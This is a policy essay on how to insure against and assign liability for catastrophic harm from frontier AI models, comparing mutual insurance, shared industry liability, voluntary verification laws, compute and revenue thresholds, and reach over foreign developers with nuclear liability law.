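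The evidence for mutuals is encouraging but not conclusive. Trout reports that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. In the nuclear industry, plant owners who want a policy from their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspections affect their premiums. Both bodies were founded after the Three Mile Island accident. American Nuclear Insurers, which belongs to investor-owned insurance companies, was already covering that plant's liability when the accident happened. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals work better, but the accident may have frightened everyone into improving. The nuclear mutual also insures the owners' own plants, while American Nuclear Insurers still handles claims from the public. Owners already have reason to protect their own property, so the nuclear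 case may be weaker evidence for a mutual that covers harm to strangers.

Insurers would also have to set a sensible price. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers can price AI risk in a way that rewards safety. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) answers partly with nuclear history. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout adds that even a crude premium, based on a developer's size and how widely it deploys its models, would discourage reckless expansion. This concedes a good deal to the skeptics, because a careful developer and a careless one with the same size and deployment would pay the same premium. The mandate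 would then work more like a tax on growth than a reward for caution.

The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the research for the December article. Trout says the AI insurance startup where the author now works did not fund it.

The 2026 essay proposes a milder approach than the article. The government would first signal that it won't challenge a voluntary mutual, and would consider a mandate only if that failed. Existing law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut out a new competitor. Trout would have members pay according to their risk, which should keep the safer ones in. But developers with few assets, or with great faith in their own models, would still have little reason to join, and I expect those are the firms the mutual would most need.

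### Binding firms to one another's debts

Friedman (2025) proposes a different kind of compulsion in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. When a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the rest of the industry would have to cover the remainder. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Friedman, a law student who wrote the proposal after a fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, hopes that developers would start to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common practices. An antitrust exemption could protect those agreements.

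Ordinarily, the other firms would pay only after the responsible firm had spent all its own money, so that it could not take risks at their expense. Friedman allows exceptions, for example if the failing developer is close to an important safety breakthrough or a foreign competitor might buy what is left of it. In such cases, the other firms' money could be a loan that the developer has to repay.

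Each firm's share would depend on how risky it is. The suggested measures of risk are computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these track a developer's scale rather than how careful it is. A large, cautious company would owe more than a small, reckless one. Trout found much the same defect in the old nuclear indemnity fees, which rose with a plant's power output.

Another problem with basing shares on true risk is that one accident could bankrupt two companies. In the earlier example, ten developers have $5 billion each. If one of the two riskier firms causes the $15 billion accident, it pays $5 billion and fails, leaving $10 billion for the other nine to pay. If they divide that in proportion to their chances of causing an accident, each safer firm owes about $560 million and the remaining riskier firm owes about $5.6 billion, which is more than it has. The nuclear pool avoids this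 by limiting what an owner pays per reactor in any year.

The nuclear pool is also the best test of whether shared liability makes firms police each other, and the results are mixed. Congress made reactor owners share liability in 1975, but as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out, they set up no effective watchdog until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Even then, they didn't always use their influence to promote openness. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. AI developers that shared liability would have the same reason to keep embarrassing evidence away from a jury.

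Weil supports shared liability for losses too large to insure, and Friedman says it could be added on top of ordinary insurance. Shared liability has to be compulsory, because a safe developer that could choose would never agree to pay a dangerous competitor's debts.

### Rewards for firms that volunteer

Several states and one bill in Congress have instead tried a voluntary approach, offering AI companies a legal benefit if they submit to outside checks or publish information. The main attraction is that officials don't have to write technical rules for systems that developers understand better. Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of this legislation, describes it as an alternative to both "command and control" regulation and industry self-regulation. Such bills are also easier to pass. An earlier Connecticut bill with similar provisions passed the state Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to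 17.

| Scheme | What the company volunteers | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | A check by a state-approved verifier | Evidence it can use in certain lawsuits | Law, from October 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | A check by a licensed verifier | A presumption that it is not liable | Committee hearings in March 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Compliance with an accredited private body's standards | A shield from tort liability | Failed in 2026 |
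| Federal RISE Act | Published information about its model | Immunity when licensed professionals use the model | Proposed in 2025 |

Connecticut's scheme is the only one in the table that has become law, and it offers the weakest benefit. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations. Each has to propose what level of risk is acceptable, how to measure it and what to do when a model falls short. A verified company that is later sued over an injury or property damage can show the jury its verification, but only if the verifier was approved to check for that kind of harm. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

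The pilot runs until March 2031, but the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it begins. That is enough time to learn whether companies sign up, but probably not whether verified models cause less harm.

Ohio's bill would go further, creating a license for the verifiers and an advisory council in the attorney general's office, according to the state legislature's official summary (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). Developers would not need a license, and the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628 Fiscal Note* identifies protection from lawsuits as their likely reason to take part. Fathom testified for the bill, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page.

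The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, relies on disclosure instead of verification. PYMNTS reports that a developer could claim immunity only if it published key design specifications and a model card, a document describing the model. The immunity would apply only when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers used the product. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* calls this "transparency as the price of limited liability." An injured patient would presumably have to sue the doctor. This is closer to the nuclear arrangement than Trout's proposal is, because the user pays and the designer is exempt. Malpractice insurance might cover one patient's injury, but it would be little use after a catastrophe that affected thousands of people.

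None of the four schemes is built around insurance. They might prevent some accidents, but they provide no new money to pay claims against a developer that causes one, and a shield or immunity could reduce what victims collect.

They also appeal more to dangerous firms. In the example above, a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 0.1% annual chance of an accident would gain at most $5 million a year from complete immunity. If verification cost more than that, only the benefit to the developer's reputation could justify it. A developer with the same assets and a 1% chance would gain up to $50 million a year, so the scheme works only if the verifier turns that developer away.

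### Can a developer's own verifier be trusted?

Weil compares verifiers to credit-rating agencies, which suggests that a lenient verifier would get more work. The Dispatch had made the same comparison about California's SB 813 in July 2025.

Supporters often answer by citing Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company whose mark appears on billions of goods. Manufacturers pay for its tests, yet people trust the results. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, and they lost money whenever a dangerous product it had passed burned a building. Today the person who buys a toaster is usually the one it might harm, so manufacturers want a mark that customers can believe. A frontier model may harm people who never bought or used it, and they can't put pressure on its developer by refusing to buy it.

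The supporters' better answer, which CSIS gave in research that Fathom funded, is government supervision. Connecticut's law provides some. The state can drop a verifier if a model it approved causes the harm the verifier was supposed to prevent and the failure exposes a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. It can also drop a verifier that ignores its approved measures. These powers make it harder for a verifier to quietly relax the standard for one good customer. But the verifiers propose those measures themselves, and up to five of them will be competing for the same developers.

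Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations, including frontier AI companies. So the conflict of interest Weil describes applies to the future verifiers, not to Fathom, their main advocate. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, names no funder for the essay.

Weil's alternative, compulsory insurance, has a milder form of the same weakness. Insurers also compete for customers, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes periods when they cut prices and relax their checks to win business. The weakness is milder because insurers eventually bear the losses from their leniency, at least until those losses bankrupt them.

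### Testing a hybrid

Cover could be partly compulsory and partly chosen. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares ways of handling liability for AI agents and calls for more work on combining them. One combination would require every frontier developer to prove that it could pay a minimum amount, and would offer a liability cap only to those that accepted a license.

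Suppose the minimum is $2 billion of insurance. A developer with $5 billion in assets causes a $15 billion accident. What happens depends heavily on the cap:

| Developer's status | Victims collect | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No license, no cap | $7 billion | Nothing |
| Licensed, $15 billion cap | $7 billion | Nothing |
| Licensed, $3 billion cap | $3 billion | $4 billion |

This developer would not benefit from the high cap because it could never pay $15 billion anyway, so it has no reason to accept the license. For a company with $300 billion and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion accident, the same cap would reduce expected losses by about $85 million a year. The license would therefore attract the richest developers, who already have the most to lose from an accident, and reduce their potential losses.

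The low cap does attract the smaller developer, but at the victims' expense. It is also worth ten times as much to a firm with a 1% chance of an accident as to one with a 0.1% chance. Officials could refuse to license the riskier firm, but because the license is optional, that firm would carry on without one. This is the hybrid's worst flaw. A reactor owner who fails a safety review may not run the plant.

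Congress might try to fix the scheme by giving licensed firms an industry pool that paid victims up to the full $15 billion. Victims would be much better off, and the developer could keep its assets. But the pool would again be voluntary, and the safer firms would have the same reasons to leave as before. Many sellers of antiterrorism technology likewise passed up the SAFETY Act's cap.

The compulsory half of the hybrid is easier to defend. Requiring every frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of cover gives victims some money whether or not the firm wants a license, and a firm can't opt out because it is poor or overconfident. If lawmakers also want a pool, they will have to make that compulsory too. Voluntary rewards are safest where they don't reduce victims' compensation. For instance, an insurer could lower the premium of a developer that passed an outside check. The insurer would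 bear the loss if the check was worthless, so it would have a reason to choose the checker carefully.

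## Where should the threshold lie, and what happens to firms below it?

A compulsory scheme needs a rule for deciding which firms must join. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare a quantity, such as computing power, with a fixed value and scrutinize the firms above it more closely. Nobody can measure danger directly, so lawmakers must choose a measurable quantity that roughly tracks it.

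Setting the threshold is harder in a liability scheme, because it may decide both whose accidents the fund pays for and who pays into the fund. People harmed by a small firm's dangerous model need the fund, but the firm could contribute little to it.

US laws set the threshold mostly by training compute and revenue. The European Union's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, as Rijo notes in *Explaining frontier model* (2026). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead look at the firm, such as its spending on AI research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses capability, and treats a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests.

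| Measure | Figure in a law or proposal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act; 10^25 in the European Union | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Revenue | $500 million a year in California and New York | A laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing |
| Capability | Within a year of the best models (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Older or specialized models that are still dangerous |
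| Character of the firm | $1 billion a year of AI research spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan's example) | A small firm that modifies someone else's model |

### Training compute

A compute threshold makes insurance easier to arrange because developers plan large training runs in advance. A developer can know that it will cross the threshold and buy cover before the model exists. Capability becomes clear only during or after training, and revenue usually comes later still.

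But training compute is hard to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing that produced synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that the developer had to repeat. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying what developers report. The research group Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their test scores, but in its *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, those estimates differed from known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 8×10^25 operations could therefore have used about 1.8×10^26. A developer facing a large bill from the pool would have a strong incentive to dispute the count.

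Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering. Reasoning models often do better with more time to work on a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding, although its training probably took less than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute rules and finds that none attaches a duty to this later use.

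### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding better data and methods, so a given capability takes less computing every year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the author's best guess is that the requirement falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate still. Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. If hardware prices stayed the same, another firm could reach the same capability for $1 million after:

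- about six and a half years, if the requirement halves each year;
- two years, if it falls tenfold each year;
- 14 months, if it falls fiftyfold each year.

The range is wide because few developers disclose their training compute and because models can do better on tests than at real work. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for a capability that takes 1.5×10^26 operations today would fall below the American threshold within a year.

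Much of the saving may come from distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the computing. The New York State Senate's original RAISE bill counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. New York later aligned its law with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, and California's definition doesn't mention distillation.

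Capable models have also become much cheaper to use. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.5, the company's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, and did better on 9 of 23 benchmarks. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. Better chips and stronger competition explain part of the fall, but after adjusting for both, *The Price of Progress* (2025) still finds that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of about 3 a year. These are prices for using a model, so they are better evidence of who can misuse one than of who can train one.

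The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a threshold equal to this year's largest run would be a fifth of the largest run next year and a twenty-fifth the year after, so more and more models would pass it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 61 to 528. The number of firms would be smaller, since one firm can train several models.

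The European threshold would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that the bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which uses the same threshold, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

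Over time, a fixed compute threshold therefore covers more firms that are far from the frontier and misses models trained with less compute that can do what only frontier models could do before. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act addresses only the first problem. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. By Epoch AI's best guess, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 100 between reviews two years apart.

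### Revenue, capability or the firm itself

Revenue is easy to check, because firms already report it to tax authorities, and it gives a rough idea of what a firm can pay. The June federal draft set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill pairs a much lower revenue threshold with a spending test.

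A firm has to pass both tests to count as large. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model for its own use and sold nothing would therefore be exempt from the audits and the registry. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, which the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists among the duties of every frontier developer. A test based on spending alone would close this gap.

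Ball and Ramakrishnan think capability would make a bad trigger for now, even though it is closest to what lawmakers care about. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. A developer could also stay out of the scheme by not looking for dangerous capabilities in its models, or by not disclosing them. If the threshold is defined relative to the best models, a model drops below it once competitors have moved a year ahead, even though it can do as much harm as before. As a partial remedy, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using several thresholds and covering any model that passes one of them, so a specialized biology model could qualify without being good at anything else.

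Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a threshold that covers any firm that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year. They argue that the list of such firms changes much more slowly than the list of leading models, and that a high threshold spares startups. It also covers risks that don't belong to any one model, such as poor security or a system built from many small models. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.) Their subject is safety regulation, but the test also suits a liability pool fairly well, because few firms can spend that much without access to a lot of capital. However, a firm can't compensate victims with money it has already spent on research, so a pool would still need proof that its members can pay.

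LawAI, the institute where Weil is a fellow, disagrees. In comments on the draft California report, it preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. It also wanted officials to be able to update any definition quickly, since every number will become obsolete. The two positions overlap, though, because Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could use compute to decide which firms it covers and then regulate each firm as a whole, which they call a sensible intermediate step.

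A company might try to avoid a spending or revenue test by splitting itself into parts. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, using tools such as the common control tests in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. California law and the federal FRONTIER Act bill both count a developer's affiliates. But the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary," so unless Congress fixes that wording, which would be easy, a company could argue that a subsidiary it owns directly doesn't count.

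Counting affiliates determines whether a subsidiary is in the scheme, but it doesn't make the parent company pay. If the subsidiary has $100 million in the bank and owes the pool $2 billion, the pool will lose most of the money unless the parent has guaranteed the payment.

### How many firms should share the bill?

A high threshold spares small firms but leaves few firms to pay. The table shows a $20 billion pool in which every member owes the same amount.

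| Members | Each owes | Collected if one member fails | Collected if 40% of members fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4 billion | $16 billion | $12 billion |
| 10 | $2 billion | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| 30 | $667 million | $19.3 billion | $12 billion |

Adding members makes each member's bill smaller and protects the fund against a single failure. It doesn't help if the same fraction of the industry fails at once, which an AI catastrophe could easily cause. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover.

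Lowering the threshold also brings in weaker firms. In the thirty-member pool, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe $667 million. If the twenty smallest members couldn't pay, the pool would collect only $6.7 billion, whereas a five-member pool would collect $8 billion even if three members couldn't pay. Members of the larger pool could pay over seven years, as reactor owners do, at about $95 million a year each. But victims would have to wait for the money unless the government advanced it.

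### Equal or scaled shares

The nuclear pool charges by the reactor, but AI developers have no comparable unit. A pool could charge every firm equally, or scale the charge to revenue or compute. Here is how an invented industry of five firms would divide $20 billion:

| Firm | Annual revenue | Share of training compute | Equal shares | Scaled to revenue | Scaled to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
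| A | $50 billion | 30% | $4 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| B | $30 billion | 25% | $4 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| C | $10 billion | 20% | $4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| D | $8 billion | 10% | $4 billion | $1.6 billion | $2 billion |
| E | $2 billion | 15% | $4 billion | $0.4 billion | $3 billion |

Equal shares would probably ruin Firm E, which would owe two years' revenue. If shares are scaled to revenue, every firm owes 20% of a year's revenue, which makes payment more likely. But Firm A then supplies half the fund, and that half is lost if A causes the accident and goes bankrupt. Firm E also pays only 2% of the cost, though it uses nearly a sixth of the industry's training compute.

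Scaling to compute corrects that, but leaves E with a $3 billion bill it probably couldn't pay. It also rewards efficient training, although a model trained with less compute isn't necessarily safer. Like the measures Friedman suggested for shared liability, both scales track a firm's size rather than how careful it is. A reasonable compromise would scale shares to revenue and set a minimum based on compute. Firms like E would have to put up security for the minimum in advance.

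Scaled shares can also prevent a jump in obligations at the threshold. With equal shares among thirty members and a $500 million revenue threshold, a firm whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would take on a $667 million obligation. It would have a strong reason to stop growing or to leave some revenue off its books, much as a reactor designer has a reason to stay under 100 megawatts. If the pool charged only for revenue above the threshold, as income tax brackets do, the firm would owe very little at first.

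### A firm below the threshold causes $5 billion of harm

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating only the largest firms may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer for the firms behind the frontier. A liability scheme could treat these firms in at least four ways. It could leave them under ordinary tort law, require them to carry a smaller amount of insurance, give them a federal indemnity, or extend the original developer's cover to them.

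Suppose a company with $400 million in annual revenue downloads a larger firm's open model, retrains it to approve invoices and sells it to businesses. The retraining introduces a flaw that criminals use to steal $5 billion. A court finds that the company was careless, but the company can pay only $200 million before it runs out of money.

California's law (reproduced by Counsel Stack) and the FRONTIER Act both count the original training run toward the company's total. Read literally, both would make the company a frontier developer, but not a large one.

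The table below applies each option to the theft, with these assumptions:

- The insurance requirement equals one year's revenue, and the company's liability above it has no cap.
- The federal indemnity copies the terms for small reactors, with a policy of $74 million and a total limit of $560 million.
- The original developer has a $500 million policy, and a pool of ten developers pays the rest.

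The last column shows how much the company would gain from a precaution that lowered the chance of the theft by one percentage point, if insurers priced the risk accurately. The same precaution would save victims $50 million on average.

| Rule | The company pays | Others pay | Victims receive | Value of the precaution to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | $200 million | Nobody, unless the original developer was also at fault | $200 million | $2 million |
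| Smaller insurance requirement | $200 million | Its insurer, $400 million | $600 million | $6 million |
| Federal indemnity | Nothing | Its insurer, $74 million; the government, $486 million | $560 million | $0.74 million |
| Original developer's cover | Nothing | The developer's insurer, $500 million; the pool, $4.5 billion | $5 billion | Nothing |

Tort law already exists and costs careful small firms nothing in advance. But the victims in this case would recover 4 percent of their losses. They could also sue the original developer, but they would have to show that it was to blame for a flaw someone else introduced.

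The insurance requirement would triple both the victims' recovery and the company's reason to be careful, but it might be too expensive. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit, so $400 million of cover would cost the company $24 million to $40 million a year, or 6% to 10% of its revenue. Many firms would give up modifying models at that price. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by basing the requirement on what the model does, so that a firm whose model writes advertisements needs less cover than one whose model moves money.

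Under the federal indemnity, victims receive less than they would under the insurance requirement, and the liability cap lets a careless company keep its $200 million. Congress could remove the $560 million limit and pay victims in full, but taxpayers would then owe about $4.9 billion and the company would still have little reason to be careful. A risk-based fee would help in principle, but officials would have to assess a great many modified models to set it.

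If the original developer's cover applies, the victims recover all their losses. Each of the ten pool members pays $450 million, although nine had nothing to do with the model, and the company that introduced the flaw pays nothing. The original developer would gain about $9.5 million from the same one-point reduction in risk, through a lower premium and a smaller expected payment to the pool. It couldn't have fixed the flaw, but it could have made the model harder to alter undetected or kept the weights private. Pool members that never publish weights would probably demand that members that do publish them pay more.

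The Future of Life Institute's model bill would also make the original developer pay if the theft was foreseeable, but no pool would back the payment. The small company would still have the weak incentive that tort law provides.

Combining two of the options works better than any one alone. The company would have to carry $400 million of insurance, and the pool could also recover the $200 million the company can pay. The original developer's insurer would pay $500 million, and the pool would cover the remaining $3.9 billion, or $390 million per member. Victims would be paid in full, and the precaution would again be worth $6 million to the company. The company's insurance would still be expensive, and developers might publish fewer models.

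This arrangement lets lawmakers decide separately which firms join the pool and whose accidents it covers, while the 100-megawatt rule settles both at once for nuclear reactors. The pool can have a high threshold for membership, such as $1 billion a year in AI spending, and still pay for accidents at much smaller firms that build on its members' models. Lawmakers then don't need to keep lowering the threshold to cover every cheap copy.

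If no pool member is responsible for a model, victims might have only a small firm's insurance and assets to claim against. This could happen if the original developer is abroad or if a small firm trained a dangerous model from scratch. If training costs really do fall tenfold a year, more small firms will train such models, and neither a compute test nor a spending test will identify them. An insurance requirement based on what the model does could still cover these firms, provided that their customers or the government checked for an insurance certificate.

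## How could foreign developers be brought in?

Foreign companies cause few problems for American nuclear liability law because a reactor stays in one place. If a reactor in Ohio has an accident, its licensee, its insurance policy and most of the victims are in the United States. A US court can deal with the claims even if a faulty valve from South Korea caused the accident.

The arrangement fails without a fixed site. Bush (2026), in *Governments would have to foot the bill for nuclear shipping*, reports that nuclear-powered ships have no global liability framework and that creating one could take decades. Until then, governments would face potentially unlimited liability for an accident at sea.

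Frontier models cross borders easily, and Trout's proposal would channel liability to their developers, who may be abroad. Nuclear law avoids this difficulty because the operator pays for a reactor accident, and foreign firms are mostly suppliers.

### Foreign suppliers and owners of US reactors

A foreign supplier to a US plant is a "person indemnified", just as a domestic supplier is, so a Korean valve maker doesn't have to register, buy insurance or join the pool. The Japanese lenders to the planned reactors in Tennessee and Alabama still want their protection in writing, and nuclear-news reports that settling the legal terms could take months or years.

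Congress has been much stricter about foreign owners. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing a reactor to any company it knows or has reason to believe is under foreign ownership, control or domination. A 1946 law had barred licenses for foreign governments and for activities outside US jurisdiction, according to the Commission's *Legislative History and Proposed Amendments* (2016). K&L Gates' *New Nuclear Regulations Expand Opportunities for Foreign Ownership and Investment* (2026) gives an example of the 1954 ban's effects: plans for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland collapsed after the American partner withdrew and left France's EDF as the only applicant.

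The ADVANCE Act of 2024 relaxed the ban for reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination*, which took effect on July 7, 2026, lists 37 countries whose governments, companies and citizens can now own a licensee. They are India and 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Turkey belongs to the OECD but is not on the list because of US sanctions, and neither China nor Russia qualifies.

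Even for a listed country, the commission must first find that the license would not harm national security or public health and safety. The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive* supports the change but points out that the commission has never published a method for making this finding.

Foreign ownership does not weaken the liability scheme. If EDF bought a large American reactor, it would need the same insurance and owe the same retrospective premiums as any other owner. If it did not pay, the United States could impose the usual penalties, suspending its license and claiming its American property, without help from a French court.

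An ownership ban works for reactors partly because nobody can run one in Maryland from abroad. But an AI developer denied a US license could still serve customers there over the internet, or publish its model weights for them to download.

### A treaty for accidents that cross borders

Nuclear accidents can also cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, a treaty adopted in 1997, sets in advance which courts hear the claims and where extra money comes from. Normally, only the courts of the country where the accident happens have jurisdiction. That country must make at least 300 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) available to victims, a sum worth about $462 million in 2014. If that isn't enough, all the member countries pay into an international fund. The fund pays only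 when a member country's courts have jurisdiction.

Each country's contribution depends mainly on how much heat its reactors can produce. In a 2014 proposal, the Department of Energy calculated that if all 30 countries with nuclear power joined, the United States would owe about $142 million at the rate of 300 Special Drawing Rights, or $462, per megawatt. A smaller charge linked to United Nations dues would bring the total to $155 million. With only six members, a cap on any one country's share would have cut the American payment to about $69 million.

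The treaty's jurisdiction rule is worth more to US exporters than the international fund. Even with 30 members, the fund would have held about $508 million, or 3% of what the American scheme can raise for one accident. Without the treaty, an American company that sold pumps to a reactor in Romania could face unlimited claims in several countries, whereas the treaty sends those claims to a Romanian court and makes the reactor's operator pay them.

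In return, American suppliers are supposed to cover the US contribution after a foreign accident. When the White House sent the treaty to the Senate in 2002, it promised that Price-Anderson money or a pool of suppliers would cover the full American share. Congress created the supplier pool in 2007. Under the U.S. Code, the pool includes foreign companies that are located or do business in the United States, if they supply reactors abroad that the treaty covers. Members would pay only after an accident, either within 60 days or in five yearly installments. A company that refused could owe a penalty of up to twice its share.

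Congress imposed a retrospective premium on foreign firms without requiring a license, but nobody can yet calculate it. The Department of Energy had until December 2010 to write a risk-based formula. In 2014 it proposed two. One would charge suppliers according to the goods and services they sell, and the other according to the part of the nuclear industry they sell to. The department's *Section 934 Report* (2018) described "substantial progress," but the Congressional Research Service found the formula still under development in February 2025. The industry was worried about how the department would divide the cost.

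An AI pool could have the same problem. Charging every reactor the same amount is simple, but a pump, a control system and a fuel shipment carry different risks. So do a chatbot and a model that runs power stations. If Congress left the formula for charges to an agency, it would be wise to put a rougher one in the statute to apply until the agency finished.

### Whom could a US court reach?

Foreign connections arise in at least three ways in AI, and they leave victims in different positions.

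| Case | Whom a US court could reach | What victims could collect |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign firm sells access to US users | Probably the firm, as well as its US business customers | The firm's US assets, any insurance it has, and money from customers found liable |
| A foreign firm's downloaded weights run on US machines | The US company running the model, but perhaps not the developer | Mostly that company's assets and insurance |
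| A US model causes harm abroad | The US developer, unless the court sends the case to another country | The developer's assets and any insurance that covers foreign claims |

To hear a case, a court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the defendant. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker injured his hand in a metal-cutting machine made by a British company. An independent distributor had sold the company's machines across the United States, but the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case because the company had not aimed its business at that state.

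A federal right to sue makes foreign defendants easier to sue in American courts. A court hearing a federal claim can consider a foreign company's dealings with the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction over it. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits Congress less than it limits the states in bringing foreign defendants into American courts. An AI statute that created a federal right to sue for catastrophic harm would have these advantages over a state law like the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

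**A foreign firm sells access.** Suppose a Chinese laboratory sells American electric utilities access to a model through its website, and an error in the model causes $3 billion of damage. A US court would probably have jurisdiction because the laboratory chose to serve and bill American customers. If the laboratory has only $40 million in the United States, in bank accounts and unpaid invoices, victims could seize that, but it would cover little more than 1% of their losses. They would have to enforce the rest of the judgment in China, whose courts have enforced few American judgments. The utilities might also owe some of the damages if they used the model carelessly.

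**Downloaded weights run on US machines.** Suppose the laboratory publishes the model for free, and an American software company with $20 million downloads it and sells it to the utilities. The victims can easily sue the software company, but it can't cover their losses. The laboratory has no American customers, and under the reasoning in *Nicastro* it could argue that making a file available to the whole world isn't doing business in the United States. Even if the victims won against the laboratory, they would find little American property to seize.

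**A US model causes harm abroad.** *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives patients bad advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but it is legally uncertain whether the American developer is liable. The patients could sue the developer in the United States, where it has its assets, but an American judge may decide that the courts where the harm happened are better placed to hear the case. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, American courts sent the victims' claims against Union Carbide to India, where the company settled for $470 million.

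Congress would also have to decide whether an AI pool pays foreign victims. U.S. nuclear law gives them less than it gives victims of accidents at home. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, its indemnity covers an accident abroad only when the nuclear material belongs to the United States, and it protects only people with a contractual link to the department's work. The limit on that indemnity is also much lower than for a domestic accident. Foreign governments would have little reason to make their developers pay into a scheme for American victims if the American pool did not cover foreign victims.

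### A name and address in the United States

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue over defective AI products. Before offering their systems in the US, foreign developers would have to name a US agent authorized to receive legal papers for them. Delivering a lawsuit to a company in China through official channels can take more than a year, but a US agent can accept it the same day.

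Appointing an agent does not increase the money within reach, which would still be only $40 million for the laboratory in the utilities example. Congress could make the requirement more useful by treating the appointment of an agent as consent to be sued in US courts. That consent can also make a judgment easier to collect abroad. English courts, for example, generally enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or had agreed to its courts' authority.

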